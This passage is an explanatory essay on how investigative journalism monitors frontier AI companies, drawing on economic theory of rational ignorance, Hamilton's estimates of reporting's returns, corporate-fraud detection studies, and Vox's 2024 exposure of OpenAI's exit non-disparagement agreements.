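# Investigative journalism as a subsidized monitor of AI companies

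## What does it mean to call the press a monitor of AI companies?

A monitor is someone who gathers and reveals information about how a company behaves, on behalf of people who cannot easily observe it. Auditors, regulators, academic researchers and reporters can all act as monitors. News organizations monitor frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. No law requires news organizations to do this, and most people who benefit from the work never pay them for it.

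The public can use AI companies' products and read what the companies choose to publish, but much of what happens inside them is hidden. Outsiders cannot read a company's contracts with its employees, suppliers or government customers. They also cannot count the people who work on safety or check whether a safety team received the computing power that managers promised it. Companies publish some test results when they release a model, but readers cannot tell what the companies left out. Outsiders learn about managers' arguments over whether a model is ready only if somebody tells them.

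AI companies don't publish even simple figures, such as how much computing power they use to train each model. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, asked them to publish this number, which they already have. She contrasted its absence with a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that "the public deserves to know what is going on".

AI companies can publish detailed reports, but they choose the subject. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) describes a threat report that Anthropic released in September 2026, with cases such as a surveillance system that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards in Mali. The report covers threats that Anthropic disrupted, so it deals mainly with other people's conduct rather than Anthropic's own safety work. Companies can also revise their promises with little notice. A third-party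 review covered in Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) found that the leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols.

### The monitoring problem

Long before AI companies existed, economists explained why large organizations are hard to monitor, first for shareholders and then for voters. In *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, Means (1931) asked who controls a company when thousands of people each own a small share of it. The article came from a joint project with the lawyer Adolf Berle, and the two published a book on the subject in 1932.

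Means's clearest case was the Pennsylvania Railroad. At the end of 1929, its largest shareholder owned 0.34% of the stock, and the twenty largest together owned 2.7%. At the annual election of directors, a small shareholder could stay away, attend and cast a vote that had almost no effect, or sign the vote over to a committee the managers had picked. The managers could therefore choose their own successors, and Means concluded that the ordinary shareholder played "only the part of the rubber stamp".

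Shareholders put up with bad managers even though they have the legal power to dismiss them. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, explained that an attempt to remove the managers will probably fail. If it succeeds, dividends and the share price rise for everyone, and the shareholder who did the work gets only a tiny part of the gain. Olson concluded that a small shareholder has no incentive to challenge the managers, "however inept or corrupt" they might be.

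A shareholder with a big enough stake has reason to bear the expense of challenging management. Means described how John D. Rockefeller Jr., who held 14.5% of the votes in Standard Oil of Indiana, set out in 1929 to remove its chairman. He wrote to the other shareholders at considerable expense, hired eminent lawyers and won with 59% of all the votes outstanding.

Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, applied similar reasoning to voters. His argument runs as follows:

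1. It makes sense to gather information only while the expected benefit exceeds the cost, and the cost is mostly time.
2. Political information helps a citizen to vote for the better party.
3. Voting for the better party changes what the citizen gets only if that single vote decides the election.
4. In a large electorate this almost never happens, so the expected benefit is close to zero, however much depends on the result.

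Downs concluded that it is rational for most citizens to stay uninformed, even though nearly all of them would be better off if everyone were well informed. Economists call this rational ignorance. Rational apathy is a broader term for staying uninformed or inactive because one's own effort would make too little difference to be worthwhile.

Olson extended the point to all large groups. He argued that even when all the members want the same thing and agree on how to get it, self-interested members will not work for it unless somebody forces them or rewards them individually. His best evidence was that no major state in modern history has managed to fund itself through voluntary payments instead of taxes, even though states can appeal to patriotism, ideology and a common culture. According to Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how groups manage shared resources, Olson's argument became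 known as the "zero contribution thesis".

People sign petitions, give to charities and read long reports on subjects they cannot influence, so the theory is wrong if it is taken literally to predict no public monitoring at all. Downs accepted that a rational person may become well informed for pleasure, because they believe an election will be very close, or to sway other voters or lobby the government. Olson thought that small groups often act together and that friends can shame each other into doing their share. The theory is more convincing as a prediction that the public will do far too little monitoring. It also suggests that a company's lobbyists have strong reasons to study AI policy closely, while most of the people affected by that policy do not.

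### How the public's position differs from a shareholder's

In November 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had sold 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each. Anyone with a brokerage account can now buy these shares, which carry one vote each. But *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise 2026) reported that Amodei and six other people would together hold 50.1% of the voting power. Even if Anthropic's outside shareholders all voted the same way, they could not outvote those seven people, whereas the small owners of the Pennsylvania Railroad could have won a vote if enough of them had combined.

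Shareholders still have more than the public has, because they own a legal claim on the company. Securities law required Anthropic to file its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) before it sold shares to the public. Shareholders who dislike its contents can sell their shares or decline to buy more.

A member of the public, as such, has no vote in an AI company and no contract with it. Chatbot users accept terms of service, but these govern use of the product and don't give them access to the company's files. The public has no general right to this information either, because freedom-of-information laws apply to government agencies, not private firms. Some statutes require AI developers to publish specific information, and campaigners want more such requirements. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on a proposal from the group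 Americans for Responsible Innovation to make companies disclose how they use AI to build new models. Anyone can read a registration statement for free, which helps, but its purpose is to inform investors.

Members of the public also cannot avoid the risk the way a shareholder can by selling stock. Someone who has never used an AI model can still be harmed if a company releases a dangerous one.

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). However, Delaware's statute on such corporations allows only shareholders with a minimum stake to sue to enforce that balance, so the general public cannot.

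### A worked example

Some illustrative numbers show how weak the individual's incentive is. Nobody has measured them. Suppose that a citizen would need 20 hours to investigate an AI company properly. Suppose that the work has a one-in-ten-million chance of changing what the company does, and that the citizen would be $1,000 better off if it did. The expected gain is the chance multiplied by the prize:

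1/10,000,000 × $1,000 = $0.0001

The expected gain is a hundredth of a cent for 20 hours' work. If the citizen values an hour at $15, the investigation costs $300, three million times the expected gain. Even if the chance of changing the outcome were a thousand times greater, the expected gain would be only ten cents. To break even, the citizen would need a three-in-ten chance or a personal stake of $3 billion.

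The result changes if we count other people's gains. Suppose ten million people would each be $1,000 better off. The same 20 hours then have an expected value of $1,000 to the group, against a cost of $300. The group would want somebody to do the work, but no self-interested member would volunteer.

This argument assumes that people are largely self-interested. A citizen who cared about strangers' gains as much as personal ones would start investigating at once. Olson granted that altruists might act for a group in this way, but he thought this had little practical importance. That seems right for most people and most companies, though some people who risk their careers to leak documents are probably exceptions.

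### Findings as a public good

An investigation's findings are usually a public good, because people can benefit from them without paying and one person's use does not leave less for others. Olson's looser definition requires only that once one member of a group has the good, it cannot feasibly be kept from the others. A newspaper can put an article behind a paywall, but other outlets are free to repeat the facts in it. If the article leads a company to test its models more carefully, people who have never heard of the newspaper are safer too.

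Everyone can use the same findings, so one specialist can do the work for millions of people. If ten million citizens each spent 20 hours investigating the same company, they would spend 200 million hours and mostly discover the same things. James Hamilton, a Stanford economist who wrote a book on the economics of investigative reporting, told ProMarket that the average story entered for a leading American investigative prize takes six months of work. That is about 1,000 hours for one person, however many people benefit. A specialist also has contacts and experience that a citizen with 20 spare hours lacks.

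This argument has a gap, because reading also takes time. At $15 an hour, five minutes with a newspaper costs $1.25, still far more than a hundredth of a cent. A strictly rational citizen would not read the specialist's findings, let alone produce them. Guy Rolnik, who interviewed Hamilton, raised a version of this objection when he said that voters are as ignorant today as they were 50 years ago, whatever the media do.

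Part of the answer is that people do not read the news only to make better decisions. Downs pointed out that everyone picks up some "free" information from conversation, or from the radio while driving. Hamilton added that a good investigation is often a good story, and that people who come for the story also learn some of the politics. His more important reply was that information can have an effect without a mass audience, because it may be enough to reach the few people who can act on it. Lawfare, a legal publication, took a similar view when Drew (2026) discussed the AI beat with another reporter on its podcast, *Scaling Laws*. It introduced their work as a way for lawmakers, regulators and civil society to keep track of the field.

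Somebody still has to pay for the six months of investigation. Governments usually fund public goods through taxes, which are compulsory and so stop people from leaving the bill to others. Downs doubted that compulsion could produce an informed electorate, because nobody can easily measure how well informed a person is or agree on how much each citizen ought to know. Investigations therefore depend on subsidies, which here means any resources that cover costs that sales do not. These include profits from a newspaper's other products, an owner's money, a foundation's grant, and the unpaid help of a source who spends evenings explaining documents to a reporter. News organizations have commercial as well as civic reasons to spend such money on investigations.

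### What counts as investigative journalism

Investigative journalism is original reporting that reveals something of public interest someone would prefer to keep hidden. Most writing about AI companies is not monitoring in this sense. Coverage of Anthropic's flotation shows which reporting qualifies and which does not.

Anthropic's notice that the sale had closed was a company announcement, and an outlet that reprinted it would have added nothing. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) was ordinary business news, accurate and useful, about an event that everyone involved wanted publicized. Reports on a new model's features are also ordinary business news. Wise read the prospectus and drew attention to the seven people with majority control, which took some judgment, but the company had already made the document public. Ritchie's article on computing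 power is commentary, because she argued that companies should release a number and did not try to obtain it.

The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* comes closer to monitoring. In August 2026, about two months before the public filing, it reported that Anthropic was preparing to give its founders extra votes, partly to protect them from pressure by outside shareholders. The article relied on two people familiar with the matter. This was original reporting on a matter of public interest that the company had not announced. But it is a mild example, since the filing would have revealed the arrangement anyway. Reporting matters most for monitoring when it reveals facts that no later filing would.

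Investigative journalism also differs from advocacy, even when both expose the same company. Hamilton's interview quotes Richard Tofel of ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, as saying that journalists begin with questions and establish facts before they know what the problem is, while advocates begin with answers. The distinction is less clear in practice, since Tofel also said that ProPublica chooses its subjects partly by whether it thinks it can make a difference.

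### A monitor without formal powers

No legislature appointed the press to monitor AI companies, so nobody can require a newspaper to investigate a particular company or to keep going when the story becomes dull or expensive. A company may go unwatched because no editor thought of it. The lack of a formal appointment also gives the press some protection, because the monitoring has no appointed head for a government to replace.

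Reporters also have no power to compel documents. A regulator can demand records where a statute allows it, and a court can order a company to hand over its emails during a lawsuit, but a company that refuses a reporter's request breaks no rule. Lying to a reporter is usually not a crime, though lying to a federal investigator can be. Reporters therefore tend to get inside information because someone decides to share it, as happened with the exit agreements that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign.

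Finally, the press cannot punish anyone. It cannot fine a company, withdraw a model from sale or dismiss an executive, and it may face a libel suit if it gets a story wrong. Publication harms a company only when other people react to it, for example when a regulator opens an inquiry, customers leave or employees threaten to resign.

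## Why do news organizations pay for investigations that readers would not?

News organizations sometimes spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on one investigation and rarely earn it all back from sales. Hamilton, the Stanford economist, explained why in an interview with ProMarket. An investigation is original work, so the outlet pays for months of reporting before it has anything to sell. Somebody also wants to keep the facts hidden, which makes the reporting more expensive. A film studio's publicists will gladly help a reporter covering a new release, but officials with something to hide will drag out a records request. When the story appears, rivals can repeat its findings within minutes, because facts can't be copyrighted under American law.

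Finding a story costs the same whether a thousand people read it or a million, which favors large outlets. A $250,000 investigation costs five cents per subscriber at a newspaper with five million subscribers and $5 per subscriber at one with 50,000. Hamilton estimated that even a strong regional newspaper, the Raleigh News & Observer in North Carolina, could manage about three deep investigations a year, at $200,000 to $250,000 each.

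Most of the benefit of an investigation goes to people who never paid for it or read it. In *Democracy's Detectives* (2016), Hamilton tried to estimate this spillover benefit in dollars. His cases come from local and state government, not from AI.

### What a series on police shootings was worth

Hamilton's best-known case is The Washington Post's 1998 series on police shootings in Washington, D.C. He described it in Nieman Reports, a Harvard magazine about journalism. The work began when a database specialist at the paper noticed that an FBI report on homicides had no data on justifiable killings by police. At least nine people then spent about eight months assembling the figures from court records, use-of-force reports and financial settlements. They found that the city's police shot and killed more people per resident than police in other large American cities. Shootings had surged as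 the department hired many new officers and introduced a new pistol.

After the series, the police chief tightened the rules on firing at unarmed people in cars and added 100,000 hours of training in the use of force. Police had shot 32 people in 1998, of whom 12 died. In 1999 they shot 11, of whom four died. Hamilton then calculated the return on the reporting:

1. Deaths fell from 12 to four, so he counted eight lives saved.
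2. He valued each life at $9.2 million, the figure that federal regulators used, which gives $73.6 million.
3. He subtracted about $4.2 million for the extra training, which leaves $69.4 million.
4. Using the Post's pay scale, he estimated that the series cost $487,000 to report.
5. Dividing $69.4 million by $487,000 gives about $143 in net benefits, in the first year alone, for each dollar of reporting.

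When he told the story to ProMarket, he rounded the numbers to a cost of $400,000 and eight lives at $9 million each, or $72 million.

The $9.2 million is what economists call the value of a statistical life. They derive it from the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 workers each want $920 more to accept a one-in-10,000 risk of death, together they want $9.2 million for a risk that will kill one of them on average.

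The first step of the calculation is the weakest because Hamilton compared one year with the next and had no comparison city. Deaths might have fallen anyway if 1998 was an unusually bad year, or because violent crime was falling across American cities. The numbers are also so small that two or three encounters ending differently would change the total by tens of millions of dollars. But Hamilton reports that the police chief said the Post made him change the policy. Fatal shootings also fell again in 2000, to one, so the 1999 drop was probably not just luck.

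The conclusion that the series was worth its cost is more certain than the figure of $143. If the series had saved one life instead of eight, the net benefit would have been about $5 million, or roughly $10 for each dollar of reporting. For society, it would have broken even if it had saved half a statistical life. Hamilton also left out the people whom police would otherwise have wounded, and everything after the first year. He left out any harm from more cautious policing too, which would lower the estimate. He told the American Press Institute, an industry research and training group, that his case studies were only a "partial" benefit-cost analysis.

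The $143 return is not typical, because the Post's series won a Pulitzer Prize and led to reform. Far fewer investigations do so than Hamilton's cases might suggest. He examined about 12,000 entries to an American prize contest for investigative reporting from 1979 to 2010. In an interview with the Columbia Journalism Review, *Book aims to pin down economic return on investigative reporting* (2017), he said that nearly 15% of the entries had led to investigations by others, about 6% to resignations, and just over 1% to new laws. Editors presumably enter their better work, so the rates for all investigations are probably lower.

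Still, one large success can outweigh the cost of many failures. If the Post had run 99 other investigations at the same cost and achieved nothing with them, all 100 would have cost $48.7 million, less than the $69.4 million that Hamilton credits to the one that worked. This argument fails if the series saved fewer than six lives.

It would be harder to make a similar estimate for reporting on an AI company. Hamilton could count police shootings before and after the series, but if a news story leads a company to delay a dangerous model, nobody can count the accidents that the delay prevented.

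Very little of the benefit comes back to the newspaper. Hamilton's example is a 2008 News & Observer series, which found that courts had convicted 580 people of killings committed while on probation in North Carolina. The series cost $216,500, and he estimated that it produced $287 in net benefits for each dollar spent. Only 6% of households in the state paid for the print newspaper. Hamilton calculated that the paper could have hired more than 90 reporters if it had captured a tenth of the net benefits.

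### When an outlet goes ahead

A simple rule describes when an outlet can afford an investigation:

extra revenue + prestige + subsidy ≥ cost

Extra revenue is the money the outlet would not have earned without the story. Prestige is the amount the publisher would pay for the reputation, prizes and higher newsroom morale the story brings. Subsidy covers the rest of the cost. The rule does not include the benefit to society, although an investigation is worth doing for society whenever that benefit exceeds the cost.

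Few editors would say they think this way, and Hamilton accepts that journalists do not set out to maximize profits. His claim is about which outlets and stories survive. An editor who loves investigations can ignore the rule for a while, but an outlet that ignores it for years runs out of money.

Suppose an investigation would cost $250,000. The editor expects it to attract 300 new subscribers at $200 each, or $60,000 in revenue, and the publisher values the prestige at $100,000. Together these come to $160,000, so the other $90,000 must come from elsewhere, whether the story would save the public $1 million or $100 million.

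The gap also grows if the story might fail. Suppose the reporters have only an even chance of finding something they can publish, and will spend the full budget either way. The expected revenue and prestige fall to $80,000, and the outlet needs $170,000 from elsewhere. A cautious publisher will therefore prefer a story that someone has already partly proved.

The missing money can come from several places:

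- Other products can pay for it. Newspapers used to get about 80% of their revenue from advertising, much of it small classified notices that had nothing to do with investigations. The Texas Tribune, a nonprofit newsroom, holds events, and unlike facts, seats at an event are easy to withhold from people who don't pay.
- An owner can absorb the loss. Jeff Bezos bought The Washington Post after years of operating losses. Hamilton cites research from the 1980s which found that individuals and families owned most of the companies in two American industries, sports teams and media, and he thinks that owners in both enjoy more than the profits.
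- Foundations and individual donors give grants, including grants for reporting on AI.
- Governments help indirectly. The United States has long supported newspapers through cheap postage and paid public notices.
- Sources and researchers do some of the work for free. The Wall Street Journal won a Pulitzer for its 2006–2007 series on companies that falsified the dates of stock options. According to the Tippie College of Business (2021) at the University of Iowa, the series drew on a 2005 study by Erik Lie, a finance professor there. The Journal did not have to discover the pattern itself.

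Prestige is the least certain number in the rule. Hamilton believes that investigations build a lasting brand, and he told ProMarket that he subscribes to The San Jose Mercury News partly because he wants to share in the effect it has. But he could not measure how much that reputation adds to subscriptions or advertising. If prestige brings in money later, anyone applying the rule would also have to avoid counting that money twice, as prestige and again as revenue.

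### How often the press finds corporate fraud

The best evidence on how these incentives work when the target is a company comes from research on corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and removed those against smaller or foreign companies, those that judges dismissed, and those that settled for less than $3 million. The frauds are "alleged" because the companies almost always settled without admitting wrongdoing.

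For each case the researchers went through about 800 news articles to work out who first brought the problem to light. In 64 cases it was the company's own managers or directors. Outsiders, a category in which the researchers included ordinary employees, detected the other 152:

| Who detected the fraud | Cases | Share of the 152 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 22 | 14% |
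| Financial analysts | 21 | 14% |
| Industry regulators and government agencies | 20 | 13% |
| Media | 20 | 13% |
| Auditors | 16 | 11% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 10 | 7% |
| Others | 17 | 11% |

The media found 13% of the frauds that outsiders detected, or about 9% of all 216 cases. That was still twice as many as the SEC, the federal agency responsible for policing these frauds, found.

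When Dyck and colleagues weighted each case by the fines and settlements that followed, the media's share rose to 24%. No other group's share rose nearly as much. They capped the largest payments so that Enron's $7.4 billion and a few others would not dominate the result. They concluded that reporters concentrate on the largest frauds because a scoop is worth more when the company is bigger. That is plausible, but front-page coverage may also increase the size of a settlement, and the result is based on 20 cases.

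These figures come from the October 2009 version of the paper. An earlier draft, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), put the media's figure at 14%. The final article, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) in the *Journal of Finance*, kept the conclusion that reputation is a weak incentive for whistleblowers, except for journalists in large cases.

The count depends heavily on how the study assigned credit. Dyck and colleagues credited the media only when the story did not attribute its information to any other source, named or anonymous. If an article quoted an unnamed employee, the employee got the credit. The Information's report on extra votes for Anthropic's founders relied on two people familiar with the matter, so it would not have counted as a media discovery. The rule therefore understates how much reporters contribute when they persuade insiders to talk and check what they hear. The researchers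 acknowledged that it can also overstate reporters' role, because an employee may have tipped off a reporter who never mentioned it. In 13 of the 20 media cases, the article made clear that the reporters had found the fraud directly.

*The Press as a Watchdog for Accounting Fraud* (Miller, 2006) reached a similar result with a different sample, accounting frauds that had led to SEC enforcement. According to CJR's *How often does the press beat the SEC to accounting fraud stories?* (2007), the press reported 75 of the 263 cases before the company or the SEC announced anything. In most of those 75, reporters repeated what analysts or lawsuits had already alleged. They broke the story through original reporting in only about 10% of all the cases. Share prices fell by an average of 12.6% when those original stories appeared, but hardly moved when an article repeated existing allegations.

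Both studies can only count frauds that somebody eventually caught. A later paper by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (2023), estimates that in normal times only a third of corporate frauds come to light. The estimate relies on the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which brought extra scrutiny to its former clients and exposed frauds that might otherwise have stayed hidden. So the press found 13% of a set that probably leaves out most fraud.

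### What reporters gain from a scoop

Reporters who expose a fraud do not usually receive a share of any fine, so Dyck and colleagues asked whether their careers improved. They compared 17 journalists who had broken a fraud story with 154 peers in similar positions at the same outlets at the same time. Someone with experience in journalism then judged whether each person had moved to a better, worse or equivalent job.

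| | Fraud reporters after 1 year | Peers after 1 year | Fraud reporters after 3 years | Peers after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better job | 18% | 10% | 24% | 22% |
| Equivalent job | 82% | 78% | 71% | 53% |
| Worse job | 0% | 12% | 6% | 26% |

On average, the fraud reporters did better after both one year and three years. If there were no real difference, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 10% of the time at one year and 5% at three years. Dyck and colleagues wrote that the journalists were more likely to find a better job, but promotion rates were almost identical after three years, and most of the advantage came from avoiding demotion.

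The sample of seventeen reporters is very small. Four of them had better jobs after three years, and if one of those four had not been promoted, the promotion rate would have dropped to 18%, below that of their peers. Talented reporters may also be more likely to find frauds and to keep good jobs, in which case the scoop did little for their careers. The researchers warned against overstating the result. It is best read as weak evidence that exposing a large company does not hurt a reporter's career and may protect it.

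Three-quarters of the journalists who exposed frauds put their names on their stories, which suggests that they expected credit. By contrast, in 82% of the cases where an employee exposed a fraud and their name was public, the employee was fired, quit under duress, or had their responsibilities changed significantly.

*Meet the press* (Call, Emett and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 462 financial journalists. Almost 80% said that exclusive stories were very important to their job performance, Talking Biz News reported. Only 43% said the same about the number of readers, according to LeCompte, who summarized the 2018 draft in *How Financial Journalists Work*. A reporter who wants a promotion therefore has reason to find something new, even if few people will read it. But only about a tenth of the journalists who received the survey answered it, and most who did worked for a handful of large outlets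 such as Bloomberg and Reuters.

### Which failures get attention

Of the 11 fraud cases that daily news outlets found, 10 came from The Wall Street Journal or The New York Times. Dyck and colleagues suggested that only famous outlets may be credible enough to accuse a large company, or that insiders may take their secret tips to famous outlets first. Rich outlets can also better afford to lose an advertiser. When Fortune was preparing a skeptical article about Enron, three of the company's executives flew to New York to argue with the editors, and its chairman telephoned the managing editor. The evidence on advertising is mixed. According to Talking Biz News' *Harvard prof*, Miller found no sign that advertising revenue influenced coverage of companies in trouble.

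The choice of targets is also skewed. Miller found that the press covers companies and frauds that interest a broad readership and cost less to identify and investigate. Journalists surveyed by Call and colleagues said they were more likely to write about a company if it was controversial or its chief executive had a colorful personality. Dyck and colleagues concluded that the media cannot effectively monitor smaller companies or "smaller and more technical violations".

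If AI reporting follows the same pattern, frontier AI companies should get more scrutiny than most businesses, because they are large and their leaders are famous. But reporters would still neglect failures that are gradual or hard to explain. A reporter who shows that an executive lied about a failed safety test has a culprit, a date and a headline. If a company instead cuts its testing period by a few days with every release, there may never be a newsworthy event. A flawed statistical method that makes a model look safer than it is could matter just as much, but a reporter would need several paragraphs to explain why.

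Small suppliers are also likely to get too little coverage. Suppose a little-known contractor tests models for several AI companies and does it badly. Investigating the contractor would also cost $250,000, but the story might bring in only $10,000 in revenue and $20,000 in prestige. The outlet would need a subsidy of $220,000 instead of $90,000, even if the contractor's mistakes endangered as many people as a scandal at a famous company.

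Good reporters can sometimes overcome this bias. The Post's series on police shootings began with an unglamorous subject, missing data in a government report. Hamilton also points to The Boston Globe's investigation of sexual abuse by priests, which drew readers in through the victims' stories and taught them how an institution had failed. Both stories had identifiable victims, but a reporter has none to write about when an AI company skips a safety check and no accident has yet followed.

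### Subscribers who pay for an advantage at work

Some readers will pay a lot for news that helps them do their jobs. Hamilton borrowed Downs's idea that people want information in four roles: as consumers, workers, audience members and voters. A badly informed voter suffers almost no personal penalty, for the same reasons that make apathy rational, but a badly informed investor loses money. Hamilton mentioned subscribers who pay $100,000 a year for a newsletter from a former Federal Reserve official.

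The Information, a subscription news site about the technology industry, sells to investors, executives and competitors who want to know AI companies' plans before everyone else does. Their subscriptions can change the result of the decision rule. If the $250,000 investigation attracted 375 new subscribers at $400 each, it would earn $150,000, and $100,000 in prestige would cover the rest of the cost without a subsidy.

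Specialized outlets with small readerships find things that general newspapers miss. Of the 20 frauds whose discovery Dyck and colleagues credited to the media, trade publications found four. The Cancer Letter exposed one at the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, and Inside Radio exposed another at the broadcaster Cumulus Media. Reporters who write for experts can also cover technical subjects without losing their readers, so they may be better placed than reporters at a general newspaper to explain a flawed safety test.

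The drawback is that subscribers' interests shape which stories the outlet pursues. An investor cares about a safety dispute if it might delay a product or drive away important researchers, but has less reason to pay for news of a harm that falls on strangers and will never cost the company money. Hamilton found signs of a similar shift in coverage of the American government. Freedom-of-information requests from local newspapers to a set of federal agencies fell by about half, while requests from Bloomberg and niche outlets, which serve people who make their living from government decisions, rose by 40%.

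A paywall also keeps most of the public from reading the article. Other outlets can repeat the main finding, but their summaries seldom include all the evidence, and they may not report a complicated finding at all. However, there is often no free alternative. Where subscriptions are the only way to cover the cost, the public is better off with a paywalled story than with none, as long as someone reports its findings outside the paywall.

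## How did reporters expose OpenAI's exit agreements?

On May 13, 2024, OpenAI announced GPT-4o, a model that let ChatGPT hold a spoken conversation. That week, the two leaders of its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, resigned. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the company's chief scientist, left with a friendly message about OpenAI's future. Jan Leike at first wrote only "I resigned". Several days later, he said he thought the company had shifted away from a culture of safety. Other members of the safety and policy teams had already left, and outsiders wondered why former staff said so little.

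In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, published by the American news site Vox on May 17, Piper (2024) reported that she had seen the agreement OpenAI gave to departing employees. It barred them from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives, and even from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or who signed and then broke it, could lose all their vested equity, the share in the company they had already earned. For many people, that equity was probably worth millions of dollars.

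Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, could talk about the choice because he had refused to sign. He had posted that he quit after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence. He then confirmed publicly that leaving without signing had meant giving up what would probably have become a huge sum. Mowshowitz (2024) wrote in the blog post *OpenAI Fallout* that everyone before Kokotajlo had signed, but this is a slight exaggeration, since at least three other former employees either refused or never received the offer.

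### How the agreement worked

On May 22, Vox published a second report by Piper, with copies of the documents. They show how OpenAI turned routine paperwork into a lifelong promise of silence:

1. OpenAI employees often received most of their expected pay as equity, which vested on a schedule set out in their contracts.
2. Employees who left had 60 days to sign a "general release", or their vested equity would disappear.
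3. A general release normally means that someone gives up legal claims against a former employer. OpenAI's version also included a non-disparagement agreement, a contract in which someone promises not to criticize a company, and a duty to keep the terms secret.
4. In return, the employee got to keep the equity they had already earned.

In practice, people often had much less than 60 days. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the offer expired after seven days. When one former employee asked for two more weeks to study the document, an OpenAI representative replied that not signing could affect their equity, and that the company was "just doing things by the book".

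When another former employee hired a lawyer and declined to sign, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his equity. Instead it told him that he would be excluded from future tender offers, the occasional sales at which staff of a private company can turn their shares into cash. This threat was nearly as strong as the first, because shares that can't be sold are worth little for the time being. It also let OpenAI truthfully say that it had never taken anyone's equity away.

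Piper asked four experts in employment law whether these terms were normal. One, the California attorney Chambord Benton-Hayes, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual". Someone who writes such agreements for a living told Mowshowitz that employees with equity should expect a non-disparagement clause, but did not defend hiding one inside a general release and considered seven days far too short.

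The wording was slightly narrower than a ban on all criticism. Employees promised not to make disparaging statements "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", according to excerpts in *Non-disparagement canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong. Beth Barnes, who signed the agreement and now leads research at METR, which evaluates AI models, wrote that she had assumed it did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. But anyone who broke the agreement became liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", with no upper limit.

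Barnes said she had since received legal advice that the agreement was probably unenforceable. One reason, according to a lawyer whom Mowshowitz cited, is that a valid contract requires each side to give something, and OpenAI offered people only what they already owned.

Even a weak contract can keep people quiet, though. Suppose that a former employee holds $2 million in equity and thinks there is a 5% chance that OpenAI would cancel it over a critical article and win in court. The expected loss is:

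5% × $2,000,000 = $100,000

The critic personally gains almost nothing from warning the public, for the same reasons that make apathy rational for everyone else. A self-interested person would therefore say nothing, despite being 95% sure of keeping the money.

### Why nobody noticed

Employees who signed promised to "now and forever keep the terms" of the agreement confidential, which made their silence misleading. Silence is almost worthless as evidence when everyone who left a company has signed a non-disparagement agreement. But the secrecy clause kept outsiders from learning about the non-disparagement terms, so if dozens of people left and none complained, the natural conclusion was that they had little to complain about.

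The secrecy also kept the problem from other employees. *Non-disparagement canaries for OpenAI* claims that many current staff did not know about the terms until Piper's reports. New hires could not bargain over a clause that nobody was allowed to mention. Most people first saw it when they were leaving, with a deadline and a lot to lose, and they could not legally warn the next person to leave. According to Piper's sources, her first report caused a "firestorm" inside the company.

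### What Altman said and what he had signed

OpenAI did not reply to Piper before her first article appeared. Afterwards, a spokesperson told her that the company had never canceled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Her sources thought this was a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality."

The next day, May 18, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted an apology. He repeated that the company had never taken back vested equity and acknowledged that its exit documents had contained "a provision about potential equity cancellation". He called it one of the few times he had been truly embarrassed running OpenAI, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." In a message to employees leaked to Vox, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the provision dated from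 2019 and the team had caught it about a month earlier.

Four days after Altman's apology, Vox published documents that several executives had signed:

| Document | What it provided | Who signed it |
|---|---|---|
| Separation letter | Employees must sign a release within 60 days to keep vested equity | Jason Kwon and Diane Yoon, vice president of people |
| Exit agreement | Lifelong non-disparagement and secrecy, in return for keeping vested equity | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer |
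| Incorporation documents of the company that handles OpenAI's equity, April 10, 2023 | Vested equity disappears without a release in 60 days; the company can reduce a dismissed employee's equity to zero and decide who may sell | Sam Altman |

Altman had therefore approved the power to cancel equity 13 months before he said he had not known what was happening. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the documents without his knowledge. Kwon did not answer directly, but apologized for the distress to former staff and said the company was working to fix the problem as quickly as it could.

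The signatures do not prove that Altman lied. Chief executives sign long legal documents without reading them closely, and he may have had no idea what the staff who handled departures were telling people. Mowshowitz found this implausible because lawyers would hardly have added such an unusual clause without asking. He also pointed out that OpenAI was still using similar language on April 29, 2024, although the company said it had noticed the problem in February. For Altman's explanation to be true, he must have either not read or forgotten an important part of what he signed.

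Todor Markov, a former employee, has since made a stronger accusation. He said in a court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*). OpenAI did not comment directly on the allegation. Markov was by then working for Anthropic, a competitor, but he told Goldman that a large fraction of his savings was in OpenAI equity, so he could lose money if OpenAI did badly.

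The courts have not settled the matter. The judge refused to accept the former employees' brief because its factual claims did not help her with the legal questions, according to *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied in Musk v OpenAI*. A jury later sided with Altman against Musk, KTVU's *Live updates* reported, but that lawsuit concerned OpenAI's nonprofit mission, not its exit agreements.

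### The release and who received it

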